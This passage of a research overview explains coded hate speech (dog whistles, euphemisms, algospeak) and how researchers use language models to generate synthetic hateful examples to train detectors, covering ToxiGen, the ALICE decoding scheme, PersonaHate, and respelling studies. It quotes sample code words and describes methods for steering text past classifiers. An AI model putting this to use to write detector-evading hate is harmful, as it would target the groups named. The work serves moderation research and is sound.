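# Generating synthetic coded hate speech to train extremism detectors

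## What coded hate speech is and why detectors lack examples of it

Coded hate speech is hateful text written to hide its meaning from outsiders or automatic filters. Social media platforms and game publishers screen much of what their users write with detectors, which are classifiers trained to recognise hateful or extremist text. Detectors learn from labelled examples, but few exist for coded hate. Some researchers therefore use a language model, called the generator, to write new hateful sentences. They label each sentence and train a detector on these synthetic examples together with real ones. This practice raises the technical question of whether the detector improves, and the moral question of whether it is acceptable to generate text that moderators want to remove.

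### Four kinds of coded wording

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds innocent to most people but has a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", in which "cosmopolitan" means worldly to most people but Jewish to some antisemites. The double meaning protects speakers, who can claim they meant only the literal one. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 such expressions, mostly American, from academic work, journalism and community wikis. Some are not hateful, such as "wonder-working power", which signals to evangelical Christians that the speaker is one of them.

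A euphemism is a mild or unrelated word that stands in for a slur or a hateful idea. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the misogynist forum Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. On Incels, "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, from the initials of Elliot Rodger, a murderer who became an icon among the forum's users. The link between word and meaning can also be arbitrary. In "Operation Google", white supremacists on the message board 4chan replaced various slurs with unrelated words.

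Implicit hate speech demeans a group by insinuation or stereotype, without slurs or open threats, and it doesn't need code words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such sentences. The example claims that people's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. It names no race, and each of its words could appear in a biology textbook.

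Algospeak is wording that people alter so that other people still understand it but automatic moderation misses it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "coc@!ne" for cocaine. The example has nothing to do with hate, which is part of the difficulty, because people use the same tricks to discuss drugs, sex or self-harm without losing their audience. The four kinds also overlap, as with the "Operation Google" words, which were euphemisms in form but were used as algospeak.

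### How a detector learns, and how researchers score it

Training a detector starts with annotators labelling each message in a collection as hateful or not. A program reads a message, scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be hateful, and compares the score with the annotators' label. It then adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection several times. Afterwards, developers choose the score above which a message is flagged, and test the detector on labelled messages that were not used in training. The detector learns which features of the text went along with the label "hateful" in the training messages, not what hate is, so if those features were mostly slurs, it learns to detect slurs.

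Two quantities describe how well it does. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and that a detector flags 40 posts, 30 of them rightly. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

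Researchers prefer the harmonic mean to a plain average because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The plain average would be 0.53, but F1 would be about 0.10. Researchers often compute F1 separately for each category when there are more than two, then average the results. This "macro" F1 gives a category with a few messages the same weight as one with thousands.

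A single score can still hide poor performance on coded posts. If 30 of the 50 hateful posts were openly hateful and 20 were coded, the detector could have caught 28 of the open posts and only 2 of the coded ones. Its recall would still be 0.60 and its F1 0.67, even though it missed 18 of the 20 coded posts.

### Why coded wording gets through

Mendelsohn and colleagues measured the effect directly in 2023. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, and filled the gap in each with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. They then ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective API, a widely used Google tool that scores text for toxicity. The sentences with dog whistles scored lowest, whether the target was Black, Jewish or transgender people. Dog whistles work by concealing their target, so a sentence of contempt for "cosmopolitans",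 read literally, attacks no protected group. More surprisingly, sentences with slurs scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that the tool did not recognise some slurs as names for groups.

That suspicion fits a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues, which found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate. A detector that does this will flag harmless talk about a group and miss attacks that don't name it. Hartmann and colleagues tested the services on several collections, each half hateful and half not. The table compares results on Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, with results on ToxiGen, where it is implicit. It omits OpenAI's service, whose published error rates on ToxiGen are inconsistent with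 its published accuracy.

| Service | Explicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (explicit set) | Implicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (implicit set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Every service missed far more of the implicit hate. Google's missed the least of it only because it flagged so much of everything. Implicitness doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The Civil Comments texts are longer, which seems to have helped every service, and ToxiGen is partly synthetic. On a third collection, of implicit hate in real posts, Perspective API missed 55% and Amazon Comprehend 25%, so the weakness is not an artefact of machine-written test sentences, though its size varies considerably.

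Large language models, which can use the context of a whole sentence, do better than older detectors but still miss many coded posts. Firoozfar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, in which two annotators had marked every coded expression, hateful or not. With four worked examples and no further guidance, GPT-5.4 found about 80% of the posts that contained altered spellings. It found 56% of those where the code was an ordinary word or sign with a new meaning, as in a dog whistle. Adding a detailed description of coding methods to the prompt raised the second figure to 71%. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most expressions in their glossary, such as "bankers", also have harmless meanings that may well be more common, so a detector that learned to flag the words would mostly flag harmless posts.

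Code words also go out of use. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough. Critics soon denounced it as racist, and the name stopped working as a dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced this change in congressional speeches, where the speakers who used "Willie Horton" shifted from very conservative to more liberal. Code words presumably turn over faster online, and this turnover makes a trained detector less effective because its training data doesn't change.

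Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple detectors, one on word frequencies and one on character sequences, and tested them on posts gathered with different keywords from those used for the training posts. Both detectors classified about 68% of the posts correctly, compared with the 55% they would have gotten right by labeling every post as not coded. More powerful detectors would probably lose less accuracy on new words, but they would also have no training examples of those words.

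### Why labelled cases are so few

Collecting more real examples is difficult because hateful posts are rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in samples drawn from a single day in September 2022. In the representative samples, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight languages. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 345,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, and only some of those would be coded. A keyword search turns up a higher share of hateful tweets, but it finds only those containing words that someone has already listed.

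The rarity of hateful tweets also lowers precision. At this rate, 29 of every 10,000 tweets are hateful. A detector that caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 120 tweets, about 100 of them by mistake. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any detector had both high precision and high recall on their real tweets, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Some false alarms were tweets that quoted hate without expressing it. The detectors were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so human moderators could use the scores to decide which tweets to review first.

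Examples of extremism are even scarcer. A 2026 academic workshop asked participants to sort chat messages from the online game World of Tanks into six categories. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026), by one of the competing teams, reports that the training data contained 42,959 messages, of which 34,797 were non-toxic, 279 were hate or harassment, 60 were threats and 24 were extremism, or about one extremist message in 1,800. The same team found that deleting duplicate messages lowered its detector's F1 from 0.60 to 0.44, apparently because the repeats had served as extra training. Fewer than 24 of the extremist messages can be coded, since the sample that *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (Karki, Kafle and Ghimire, 2026) prints for the category refers to Nazis outright.

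A detector's progress is hard to measure with only 24 extremist messages. Developers usually hold back part of the training data for this, and a tenth would include only two or three of those messages. Detecting one more or one fewer would then change the measured recall by a third or a half. Karki and colleagues imported 16,225 toxic comments from an older public collection to add examples of insults, threats and other offences, but that collection had no category for extremism. They therefore had a language model write 100 extremist messages, about four for every real one.

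Even with plenty of raw text, someone must still label it. De Kock and colleagues gathered 19.4 million posts from Incels and Stormfront, then hired doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in such groups to decide which words belonged to each group's private vocabulary. An ordinary annotator would miss many of the codes, which are meant to escape outsiders' notice, and the members who know them best have little reason to help.

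### Writing the missing examples

A language model can generate the missing examples if it can reproduce the codes and their meanings. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on both. When asked for examples of dog whistles, it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary (45%), including 69% of the formal expressions typical of political speech but only 13% of the informal ones from the internet. When given an expression and simply asked what it meant, it gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers. Adding a definition of dog whistles and a hint that the meaning was secret raised this to 54.3%.

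Later models have improved on this, mainly when given context. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024, to define words from the Incels forum. It got 44.7% right when given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when also given full instructions and ten posts containing the word. On Stormfront, whose users rely more on acronyms and symbols, it got 73.5% right with ten posts. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose particular dog whistles. If that is true of generators in general, they will write most fluently in codes that outsiders have already deciphered, but detectors have a greater need for examples of undeciphered codes.

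People can reasonably disagree about whether a synthetic example uses coded hate speech or only mentions it. An antisemite who complains about "cosmopolitans" uses the word to say something, whereas a glossary that lists "cosmopolitan" as a code word mentions it, referring to the word itself. A synthetic example is a complete hateful sentence, but nobody asserts it, and it is stored under the label "hateful".

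## How language models are made to write implicitly hateful sentences

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one, adding it to the text, and repeating. Researchers can steer this process towards implicit hate by showing the model examples, training it further on hateful posts, or describing a speaker whose views it should express. They can also start from real messages and change only the wording. The methods differ in how varied the sentences are and in how much of the hate is coded.

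### ToxiGen: continuing a list of sentences

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *TOXIGEN*, the dataset on which Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services, by having GPT-3 write 274,186 sentences about 13 groups, including Black, Jewish and Muslim people, women, and people with disabilities. They aimed for half of the sentences about each group to be hateful and half harmless, because older datasets teach detectors to rely on group names. In one of those datasets, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. If each group has as many harmless sentences as hateful ones, its name no longer predicts the label.

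Hartvigsen and colleagues started with seed sentences, taking implicitly hateful ones from Reddit and hate forums and harmless ones from blogs and news articles. Because suitable sentences were scarce, they gave GPT-3 the few they had, read its output, added the best results to the seeds and repeated the cycle. They ended with a hateful and a harmless set for each group, 26 sets in all.

To produce a new sentence, a program drew five seeds at random from one set and listed them, and GPT-3 wrote the next item. GPT-3 usually followed neutral statements about Asian people, such as "there are hundreds of asian cultures", with another neutral one, and often followed insinuations with another insinuation. Annotators rated 8,960 of the finished sentences. Among those GPT-3 had written this way, they judged 57.9% of the sentences from hateful seeds to be toxic and 90.0% of those from harmless seeds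 to be harmless. ToxiGen labels each sentence by its seeds, so roughly two in five of its "hateful" sentences may not be hateful.

In a separate test, three annotators judged each of 792 machine-written sentences, and for 90.5% of the sentences, most of them thought the author was a person. The test included no human-written sentences, so it can't show how often the same annotators would have recognised a human author.

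Hartvigsen and colleagues count a sentence as implicit if it contains no word from a list of profanities. They report that 98.2% of the collection is implicit, and averaging their figures for the hateful half gives about 97%. The share of open hate may be higher than the remaining 3%, because a blunt statement that a group is inferior counts as implicit if it contains no profanity. Few of the sentences can be dog whistles, because Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted sentences that name the group, and a dog whistle hides its target. Codes do appear occasionally, as in a sentence thanking "MGTOW", a misogynist movement. The annotators rated it harmless, probably because they didn't recognise the name.

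### ALICE: a detector inside the generator

Nothing in this procedure ensures that a detector would miss the sentences. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore built ALICE, a decoding scheme, which is a rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. ALICE ranks the candidates by a combination of two scores, one from the language model and one from a detector:

log p(wᵢ₊₁ | w₀:ᵢ) ∝ λ_L log p_LM(wᵢ₊₁ | w₀:ᵢ) + λ_C log p_CLF(w₀:ᵢ₊₁)

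Here w₀:ᵢ is the text so far and wᵢ₊₁ is a candidate for the next word. The term p_LM is the probability GPT-3 gives the candidate, and it keeps the sentence fluent and similar in style to the seeds. The term p_CLF is the probability the detector gives that the text, with the candidate added, belongs to the class the researchers want it to choose. The weights λ_L and λ_C set how much each term counts, and Hartvigsen and colleagues set both to 0.5.

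Suppose the seeds are hateful and the researchers want a sentence that the detector classes as harmless. GPT-3 gives word A a probability of 0.4 and word B a probability of 0.2. The detector's probability for "harmless" is 0.1 if the text continues with A and 0.6 if it continues with B. With equal weights, the ranking depends on the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.04 for A and 0.12 for B. ALICE therefore ranks B higher, although GPT-3 alone would rank A higher.

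ALICE keeps the ten best partial sentences, extends each one, and keeps the ten best results, repeating this up to a length of 30 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hartvigsen and colleagues used it in two ways with HateBERT, a detector whose underlying language model had further training on abusive text. Steering hateful seeds towards "harmless" should produce hate that the detector misses, and steering harmless seeds towards "hateful" should produce sentences that it wrongly flags.

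To measure ALICE's effect, they took 125 sets of seeds and generated one sentence from each with ALICE and one without. HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the ALICE sentences and 16.8% of the others. But ALICE also made the output milder. Annotators rated 40.3% of the ALICE sentences from hateful seeds as toxic, compared with 67.7% of those generated without it. This follows from the formula, since the easiest way to get a detector to classify a sentence as harmless is to write a harmless one.

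The larger sample of 8,960 sentences gave the opposite result on toxicity, with 66.9% of the ALICE sentences from hateful seeds being toxic, compared with 57.9% of the ordinary ones. HateBERT missed 59.0% of the toxic ALICE sentences and 26.9% of the toxic ordinary ones. The seeds weren't matched in this sample, so some of the difference may come from them, but the matched test had only 62 hateful sets. ALICE's sentences were harder for HateBERT in both samples, but it remains unclear whether ALICE makes them less hateful. Only 14,174 of ToxiGen's sentences, about 5%, come from ALICE, and ordinary continuation produced the rest.

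### What detectors gained from ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two existing detectors, HateBERT and a version of the language model RoBERTa, on ToxiGen and tested them on three human-written collections. Social Bias Frames contains social media posts, the Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets, and DynaHate contains sentences that people wrote to make a detector misclassify them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

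| Test collection | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test sentences | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both detectors improved on all three human-written collections, by 0.05 to 0.19, but they had started close to chance. Even after training, the best result on human text was 0.71, compared with 0.93 and 0.96 on ToxiGen's own sentences. This gap suggests that much of what the detectors learned was specific to GPT-3's sentences. The experiment also did not include detectors trained on an equal number of human-written examples, so it shows that training on ToxiGen was better than no further training, but not whether it was as good as training on real data.

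ALICE's contribution to these gains is small. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained each classifier on ALICE sentences alone and on an equal number of ordinary generated sentences alone. RoBERTa did slightly better with ALICE on all three human-written collections, by 0.01 to 0.03. HateBERT did better with ordinary sentences on two of them, including by 0.05 on DynaHate. Combining the two sets, as in the table, generally gave the best results, but the combined set had twice as many examples as either one.

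### Fine-tuning the generator, or searching for its instructions

Unlike ToxiGen's method, fine-tuning changes the generator itself. Researchers continue the model's training on hateful posts until its ordinary output resembles them. *Prompt-GAN* (Govers, 2022) describes how Tomer Wullach and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. They merged several public collections of labelled posts, including one from Stormfront, and fine-tuned the model on 89,514 of the posts. The model then generated hateful and harmless texts, and Wullach and colleagues kept the 100,000 that a detector trained on the real posts rated most likely to belong to their class.

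This filter selects against coded hate. A detector trained mostly on open hate is most confident about slurs and threats, so the filter favours texts that the detector already recognises and drops many that it would miss. HateGAN, an earlier system by Cao and Lee that Govers also describes, has a similar bias because its training rewards the generator for text that a scoring program already counts as toxic. ALICE's formula instead rewards text that its classifier does not count as toxic.

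Govers's own system, Prompt-GAN, has the same purpose but doesn't fine-tune the generator. It searches for instructions that make GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an openly available model of the same type, write like a chosen class of posts. A program collects words, names and events typical of that class and builds an instruction from them. The generator writes a batch of texts, a detector compares them with real posts, and the program uses the comparison to revise the instruction. This needs about half the memory and running time of fine-tuning.

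Not fine-tuning the generator also avoids the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases part of what a model learned earlier. A model that loses its knowledge of people and events can write only about the topics in its new training set. Govers wanted synthetic posts about other topics too, because detectors soon have to classify posts about events that no collection covers yet.

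Prompt-GAN imitated three collections: posts from Stormfront, tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and tweets labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. The third collection allowed Govers to request implicit hate as a separate class. He listed a language model's ability to keep implicit and explicit hate apart as an assumption, not a finding. Across the three collections, adding the synthetic posts raised detectors' F1 by up to 10.1%. This F1 is an average over all classes, so it doesn't measure the gain on implicit hate.

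### Altering real messages

Researchers who already have some labelled coded messages can also make altered copies of them. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, studied hate expressed through circumlocution, metaphor and sarcasm, and the detectors they tested failed on it too. Their collection includes altered copies of messages, each labelled with the alteration that produced it. Damo, Petiot and colleagues (2026), in *PEACE 2.0*, built the same kinds of alteration into an online tool for studying hate speech, where users can apply them to their own messages.

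The alterations are meant to change how a message is written but keep its hateful meaning, so that the altered copy can have the same label as the original. The table shows each alteration applied to the harmless sentence "Paris is a very crowded city".

| Alteration | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Replace a named person, place or organisation | Rome is a very crowded city |
| Adjust an adverb of degree | Paris is an extremely crowded city |
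| Add an adverbial modifier | Paris is usually a very crowded city |
| Replace an adjective with a synonym | Paris is a very congested city |
| Replace an expression typical of the subject with a similar one | Paris is a very crowded metropolis |
| Randomly replace, insert, swap or delete words | Paris is very a crowded city |
| Translate into another language and back | Paris is a city with a great many people |

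These changes are fairly safe when the hate lies in a stereotype, which survives a change of adverb, but much riskier when it lies in a particular word. A synonym program could turn "cosmopolitan" into "worldly" and lose the antisemitic meaning. Replacing "Willie Horton" with another name would remove the dog whistle. The altered sentences would still be labeled "hateful", so a detector trained on them would learn to flag harmless text. Random deletion can also make a label wrong by removing a "not".

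Damo and colleagues don't test how often the alterations preserve a message's meaning. Their experiments cover other parts of the tool, which explain why a message is hateful and draft replies to it. If the alterations work as intended, any hate in the altered messages is implicit, because all the hate in the originals was. But the method can only reword insinuations that someone has already found and labelled. In *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully*, Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata instead had language models write new implicit messages, and sorted them into easy, medium and hard by how much they challenged a detector.

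### PersonaHate: many speakers, many groups

A model that receives the same request many times tends to return variations of a few sentences, and a detector learns little from the additional examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, try to prevent this by including a different persona in each request. A persona is a short profile of a speaker's background, attitudes and way of talking.

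Zhang and colleagues collected about 457,000 profiles from two sources. For the hateful profiles, they took posts written between 2016 and 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. They kept posts of more than 500 characters that Perspective API had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a profile of each post's likely author. One profile, based on a long complaint about a television series, describes a disgruntled viewer with strong opinions about traditional gender roles. Removing near-duplicates reduced these profiles from 305,616 to 257,473. The researchers then added 200,000 general profiles from PersonaHub, a public collection. Most of these have no connection to hate.

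The choice of posts probably favours open hate. In tests by Mendelsohn and colleagues, Perspective API gave its lowest scores to dog whistles, so a writer who used only coded language would rarely have reached 0.7. The profiles therefore describe people whose hostility existing software could already detect. PersonaHub's speakers may offset this somewhat, and Zhang and colleagues included them partly to obtain milder and more indirect prejudice.

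#### Choosing 2,285 profiles

A random sample of the profiles would contain many of the commonest type, such as the angry political commentator, and few of the rarer ones. Zhang and colleagues used farthest point sampling instead. A program first turns every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It picks one profile at random and then adds others by the rule:

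pₜ₊₁ = arg max over i ∉ Sₜ of [ min over j ∈ Sₜ of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ) ]

Sₜ is the set of profiles chosen after t steps, and eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of profiles i and j, scaled to length 1. The product eᵢ · eⱼ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, so 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ measures the distance between them. The program finds the distance from each unchosen profile to its nearest chosen profile, then adds the one for which this distance is greatest.

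Suppose the program has already chosen a preacher and a gamer. A second preacher is 0.1 away from the first and 0.9 away from the gamer. A retired soldier is 0.5 away from the first preacher and 0.6 away from the gamer. The program adds the soldier, because the soldier's nearest chosen neighbour is 0.5 away and the second preacher's is only 0.1 away.

Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure separately on each source and got 1,285 profiles from 4chan and 1,000 from PersonaHub. The average distance from a chosen profile to its nearest chosen neighbour was 0.415, compared with 0.312 in a random sample of the same size. The largest distance from any profile in the pool to its nearest chosen one fell from 0.781 to 0.686. The selection gives unusual speakers more weight than they have online, which suits a training set meant to cover many cases but makes it a poor guide to how common each kind of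 hate is.

#### Eight generators and 34 groups

Zhang and colleagues combined each profile with 34 groups, including Jews, refugees, men and atheists, and asked for both a positive and a negative view of each group. They sent all 155,380 requests (2,285 profiles × 34 groups × 2 views) to eight models. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and five were smaller ones that anyone can download. After removing refusals and stray formatting, they had 791,283 texts. Generating them cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours of processing on graphics chips.

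The number of texts per generator ranged from 19,130 for Claude 3 Haiku to 154,190 for Llama 3.1, mainly because of refusals. To test whether each generator contributed something distinct, Zhang and colleagues spread reference points across the embedding space and counted how many were closest to a text by each model. Claude's texts made up 2.4% of the total but were closest to 5.8% of the points, while Llama's made up 19.5% and were closest to 22.4%. No generator dominated, and leaving out any one of them changed the coverage by 3 to 8%.

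#### How much variety the profiles add

The most direct test compared texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without profiles. Zhang and colleagues found that the average distance between pairs of texts, again measured as 1 minus cosine similarity, was 0.42 without profiles and 0.58 with them. Texts also tended to differ more when their profiles did, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The size of the increase is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini refused nearly all direct requests. The texts without profiles must come from the few requests it answered, unless the comparison included the refusals, which would all resemble one another.

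The general profiles from PersonaHub contributed more to this variety than the hateful ones from 4chan. Texts from PersonaHub speakers were 0.62 apart on average, compared with 0.51 for texts from 4chan speakers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their hateful texts with those in HateBenchSet, an earlier collection of 7,838 texts that six models wrote without profiles. The average distance between texts about the same group was 0.580 in PersonaHate, 13% higher than the 0.512 in HateBenchSet. According to the paper's table, PersonaHate was more varied for 31 of the 34 groups and less varied for women, atheists and Buddhists. In samples of equal size, it also contained about 22% more distinct words.

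Distance alone is an imperfect measure of useful variety. OPT, an older model used for HateBenchSet, had the highest score in either collection, 0.758, but Zhang and colleagues describe many of its texts as unstructured fragments, which are far apart because they have little in common with anything. GPT-4, whose texts they call coherent but formulaic, scored 0.373. With profiles, every generator scored between 0.449 and 0.577. This narrow range is probably better evidence for the method than the 13% figure, since OPT's fragments raise the HateBenchSet average.

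The texts are less convincing as human writing than ToxiGen's figure of 90.5% suggests. Zhang and colleagues mixed PersonaHate texts with real posts and asked annotators who had written each one. The annotators attributed 59.0% of the synthetic texts and 77.5% of the real posts to people. Even the real posts fell well short of 90%, so ToxiGen's result may be partly due to annotators answering "human" by default.

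#### How much of it is hate, and how much is coded

A panel of six automatic judges labelled only 109,788 of the texts in PersonaHate, or 13.9%, as hate. This is partly because half of the requests asked for a positive view, but many requests for a negative view must also have produced text that the judges didn't label as hate. The rate ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues also report that 21.3% of the texts GPT-4o-mini wrote with 4chan profiles were hateful, and 6.8% of those it wrote with PersonaHub profiles. Its overall rate can't be lower than both of these, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong or refer to a different set of texts.

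Nobody has reported how many of the 109,788 hateful texts are coded rather than open. Zhang and colleagues say that the collection contains both extremist rhetoric and implicit or coded prejudice, but the judges voted only on whether each text was hateful. Dog whistles are probably rare, because every request names its target, as ToxiGen's seeds do. A text also needed four of the six votes to count as hateful, so coded hate that most of the judges missed is labelled "non-hate" in the collection.

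## Producing new code words and spellings

ToxiGen and PersonaHate contain few code words. To train a detector to recognize a code word, researchers need sentences that contain it. They can respell a known term, changing its letters but leaving it readable, as in "Kovit" for "Covid". They can place a known code word in new sentences, such as new complaints about "cosmopolitans". They can also coin a code word by giving an ordinary word, number or sign a new hateful meaning, as 4chan users did with the "Operation Google" words.

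Labels are more reliable for some of these tasks than for others. A respelled slur is still a slur, so the original sentence's label nearly always fits the copy. Labels are less reliable when a generator places an existing code word in a new sentence, because it may use a word like "cosmopolitan" in its ordinary, harmless sense. A newly coined term has a hateful meaning only in the researchers' own list, so its label depends on a convention that readers don't share.

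Published work on hate and extremism has covered respelling and placement, but hardly any of it has tried coining new code words. Language models can do something similar. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had them develop indirect wording in a simulation, though none of the three scenarios concerned hate speech. Nobody appears to have published a hate speech detector trained on code words that a model coined.

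### RAKSHAK's hundred messages

Karki and colleagues combined respelling and placement to produce the 100 extremist messages they added to the 24 real ones from World of Tanks. They started with terms from the real messages, including slurs, political references and radicalisation vocabulary. Grok, a language model from xAI, expanded this list with altered spellings, other word forms and related terms. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote short chat messages, although its safety refusals complicated the work.

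Few of the 100 messages are likely to be coded in the full sense. At least some of the real messages that supplied the terms were openly extremist, and a reader can still recognize an open term when an odd spelling hides it from a filter. Karki and colleagues wanted more examples of a rare category rather than new codes.

They trained three detectors for the workshop's task of sorting messages into six categories. The best, RAKSHAK, placed 7th among 35 teams.

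| Detector | Synthetic extremist messages | Imported toxic comments | Additional training methods | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100 | 0 | No | 0.5252 |
| M1 with imported comments | 100 | 16,225 | No | 0.5512 |
| RAKSHAK | 100 | 16,225 | Yes | 0.5883 |

The additional methods included a language model's explanations of why particular messages were toxic, and separate training in recognising threats and extremism. In the comparison, the imported comments produced a gain of 0.026 and the additional methods a gain of 0.037. The comparison does not measure the effect of the synthetic messages, because all three detectors were trained on them.

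Macro F1 would be too coarse for that purpose anyway, because it averages six categories. Even a rise in F1 on extremism from 0.20 to 0.50 would add only 0.05 to the average. Karki and colleagues don't report separate scores for each category.

The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the 100 messages. They never checked whether any of the messages matched a test message word for word, and a match would have inflated the score. They also found the synthetic messages grammatically cleaner than real game chat. Because four out of five extremist messages in the training data were synthetic, a detector could have learned to associate clean grammar with extremism, which would not help it with the messages players actually type.

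### How much coding a reader can follow

A code is useful to its speakers only if the intended readers understand it and the detector misses it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure both comprehension and detection on the same sentences. They studied COVID-19 misinformation and left hate speech to later work.

The researchers wrote 20 false statements of 10 to 15 words each. GPT-4o identified the six words in each statement that contributed most to its classification as misinformation. A researcher then altered these words by hand at five levels, starting with the most important word and changing roughly one more at each level. Doing this separately for seven strategies, including unusual spellings, sound-alikes, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words, produced 700 altered statements.

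Seven language models then did two tasks. In the detection task, each model judged whether a statement contained misinformation. In the recovery task, it tried to reconstruct each altered word, and Fillies and colleagues counted a word as recovered if the answer was at least 95% similar to the original. "Understanding" here means reconstruction by a language model, since no human readers took part.

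Both success rates usually fell as the number of altered words rose. Fillies and colleagues described the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 1 and drops towards 0:

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − x₀)))

Here d is the level of alteration, and p(d) is the share of statements detected or words recovered at that level. The share falls to one half at x₀, where the exponent is zero and p = 1/(1 + 1), and k sets how steeply the curve drops around that point. Fitting the curve to the measured shares gives the values of k and x₀.

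The code-word detection curve for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, has steepness k = 1.48 and midpoint x₀ = 2.71. Roughly 2.7 code words in a statement were therefore enough to halve detection. The curve puts detection at 1/(1 + e^(−1.05)), or about 0.74, with two code words and at about 0.39 with three.

The recovery curve crossed one half at 0.85 code words, so recovery had already dropped below half by the first replacement. The model recovered a single code word in only about 40% of cases. An appendix to the paper gives the detection threshold as 3.70 instead of 2.71, which would widen the gap.

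All seven models showed the same order, with recovery thresholds for code words between 0.50 and 1.17 and detection thresholds between 1.67 and 3.70. The exact values are not very reliable, because each curve was fitted to six points from 20 statements. The recovery thresholds of the Mistral and Qwen models also agree to four decimal places, which looks more like an artefact of the fitting than a coincidence.

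By contrast, GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements after the researcher respelled the words at all five levels, and it could reconstruct most of them. Substitutions such as "@" for "a" are common in the text used to train language models. Synthetic respellings would therefore probably help a detector built on a large language model less than one that relies on a fixed list of words.

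#### What this means for coined codes

The gap between 0.85 and 2.7 may mean less than it appears to, because the two tasks measure different things. The recovery task concerns only the replaced word, while the detection task concerns the whole statement, which still contains several other telling words. The 95% rule is also strict. By the same measure, GPT-4o-mini lost half of the paraphrased words at a level of 0.76, even though a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning clear. Some of the apparent loss of meaning is probably just a failure to guess the exact original word.

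Still, the experiment points to a real problem for anyone who coins a code word. In coded hate speech, the whole attack often depends on a single word, so most of the audience would miss it if the speaker had invented that word. The new word would also do little to avoid detection if the rest of the sentence was hostile enough for a detector to flag.

Communities get round this by learning the code. Fillies and colleagues argue that shared references and repeated exposure let members of a group follow more heavily altered text than outsiders can. They didn't test this, but it fits de Kock and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.3 correctly defined far more Incels vocabulary after reading ten posts containing each word. Readers have had no such exposure to a newly coined code word, so a synthetic sentence with three or four of them is a poor imitation of real coded speech, because hardly anyone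 would post it and expect to be understood.

### Collecting codes that people already use

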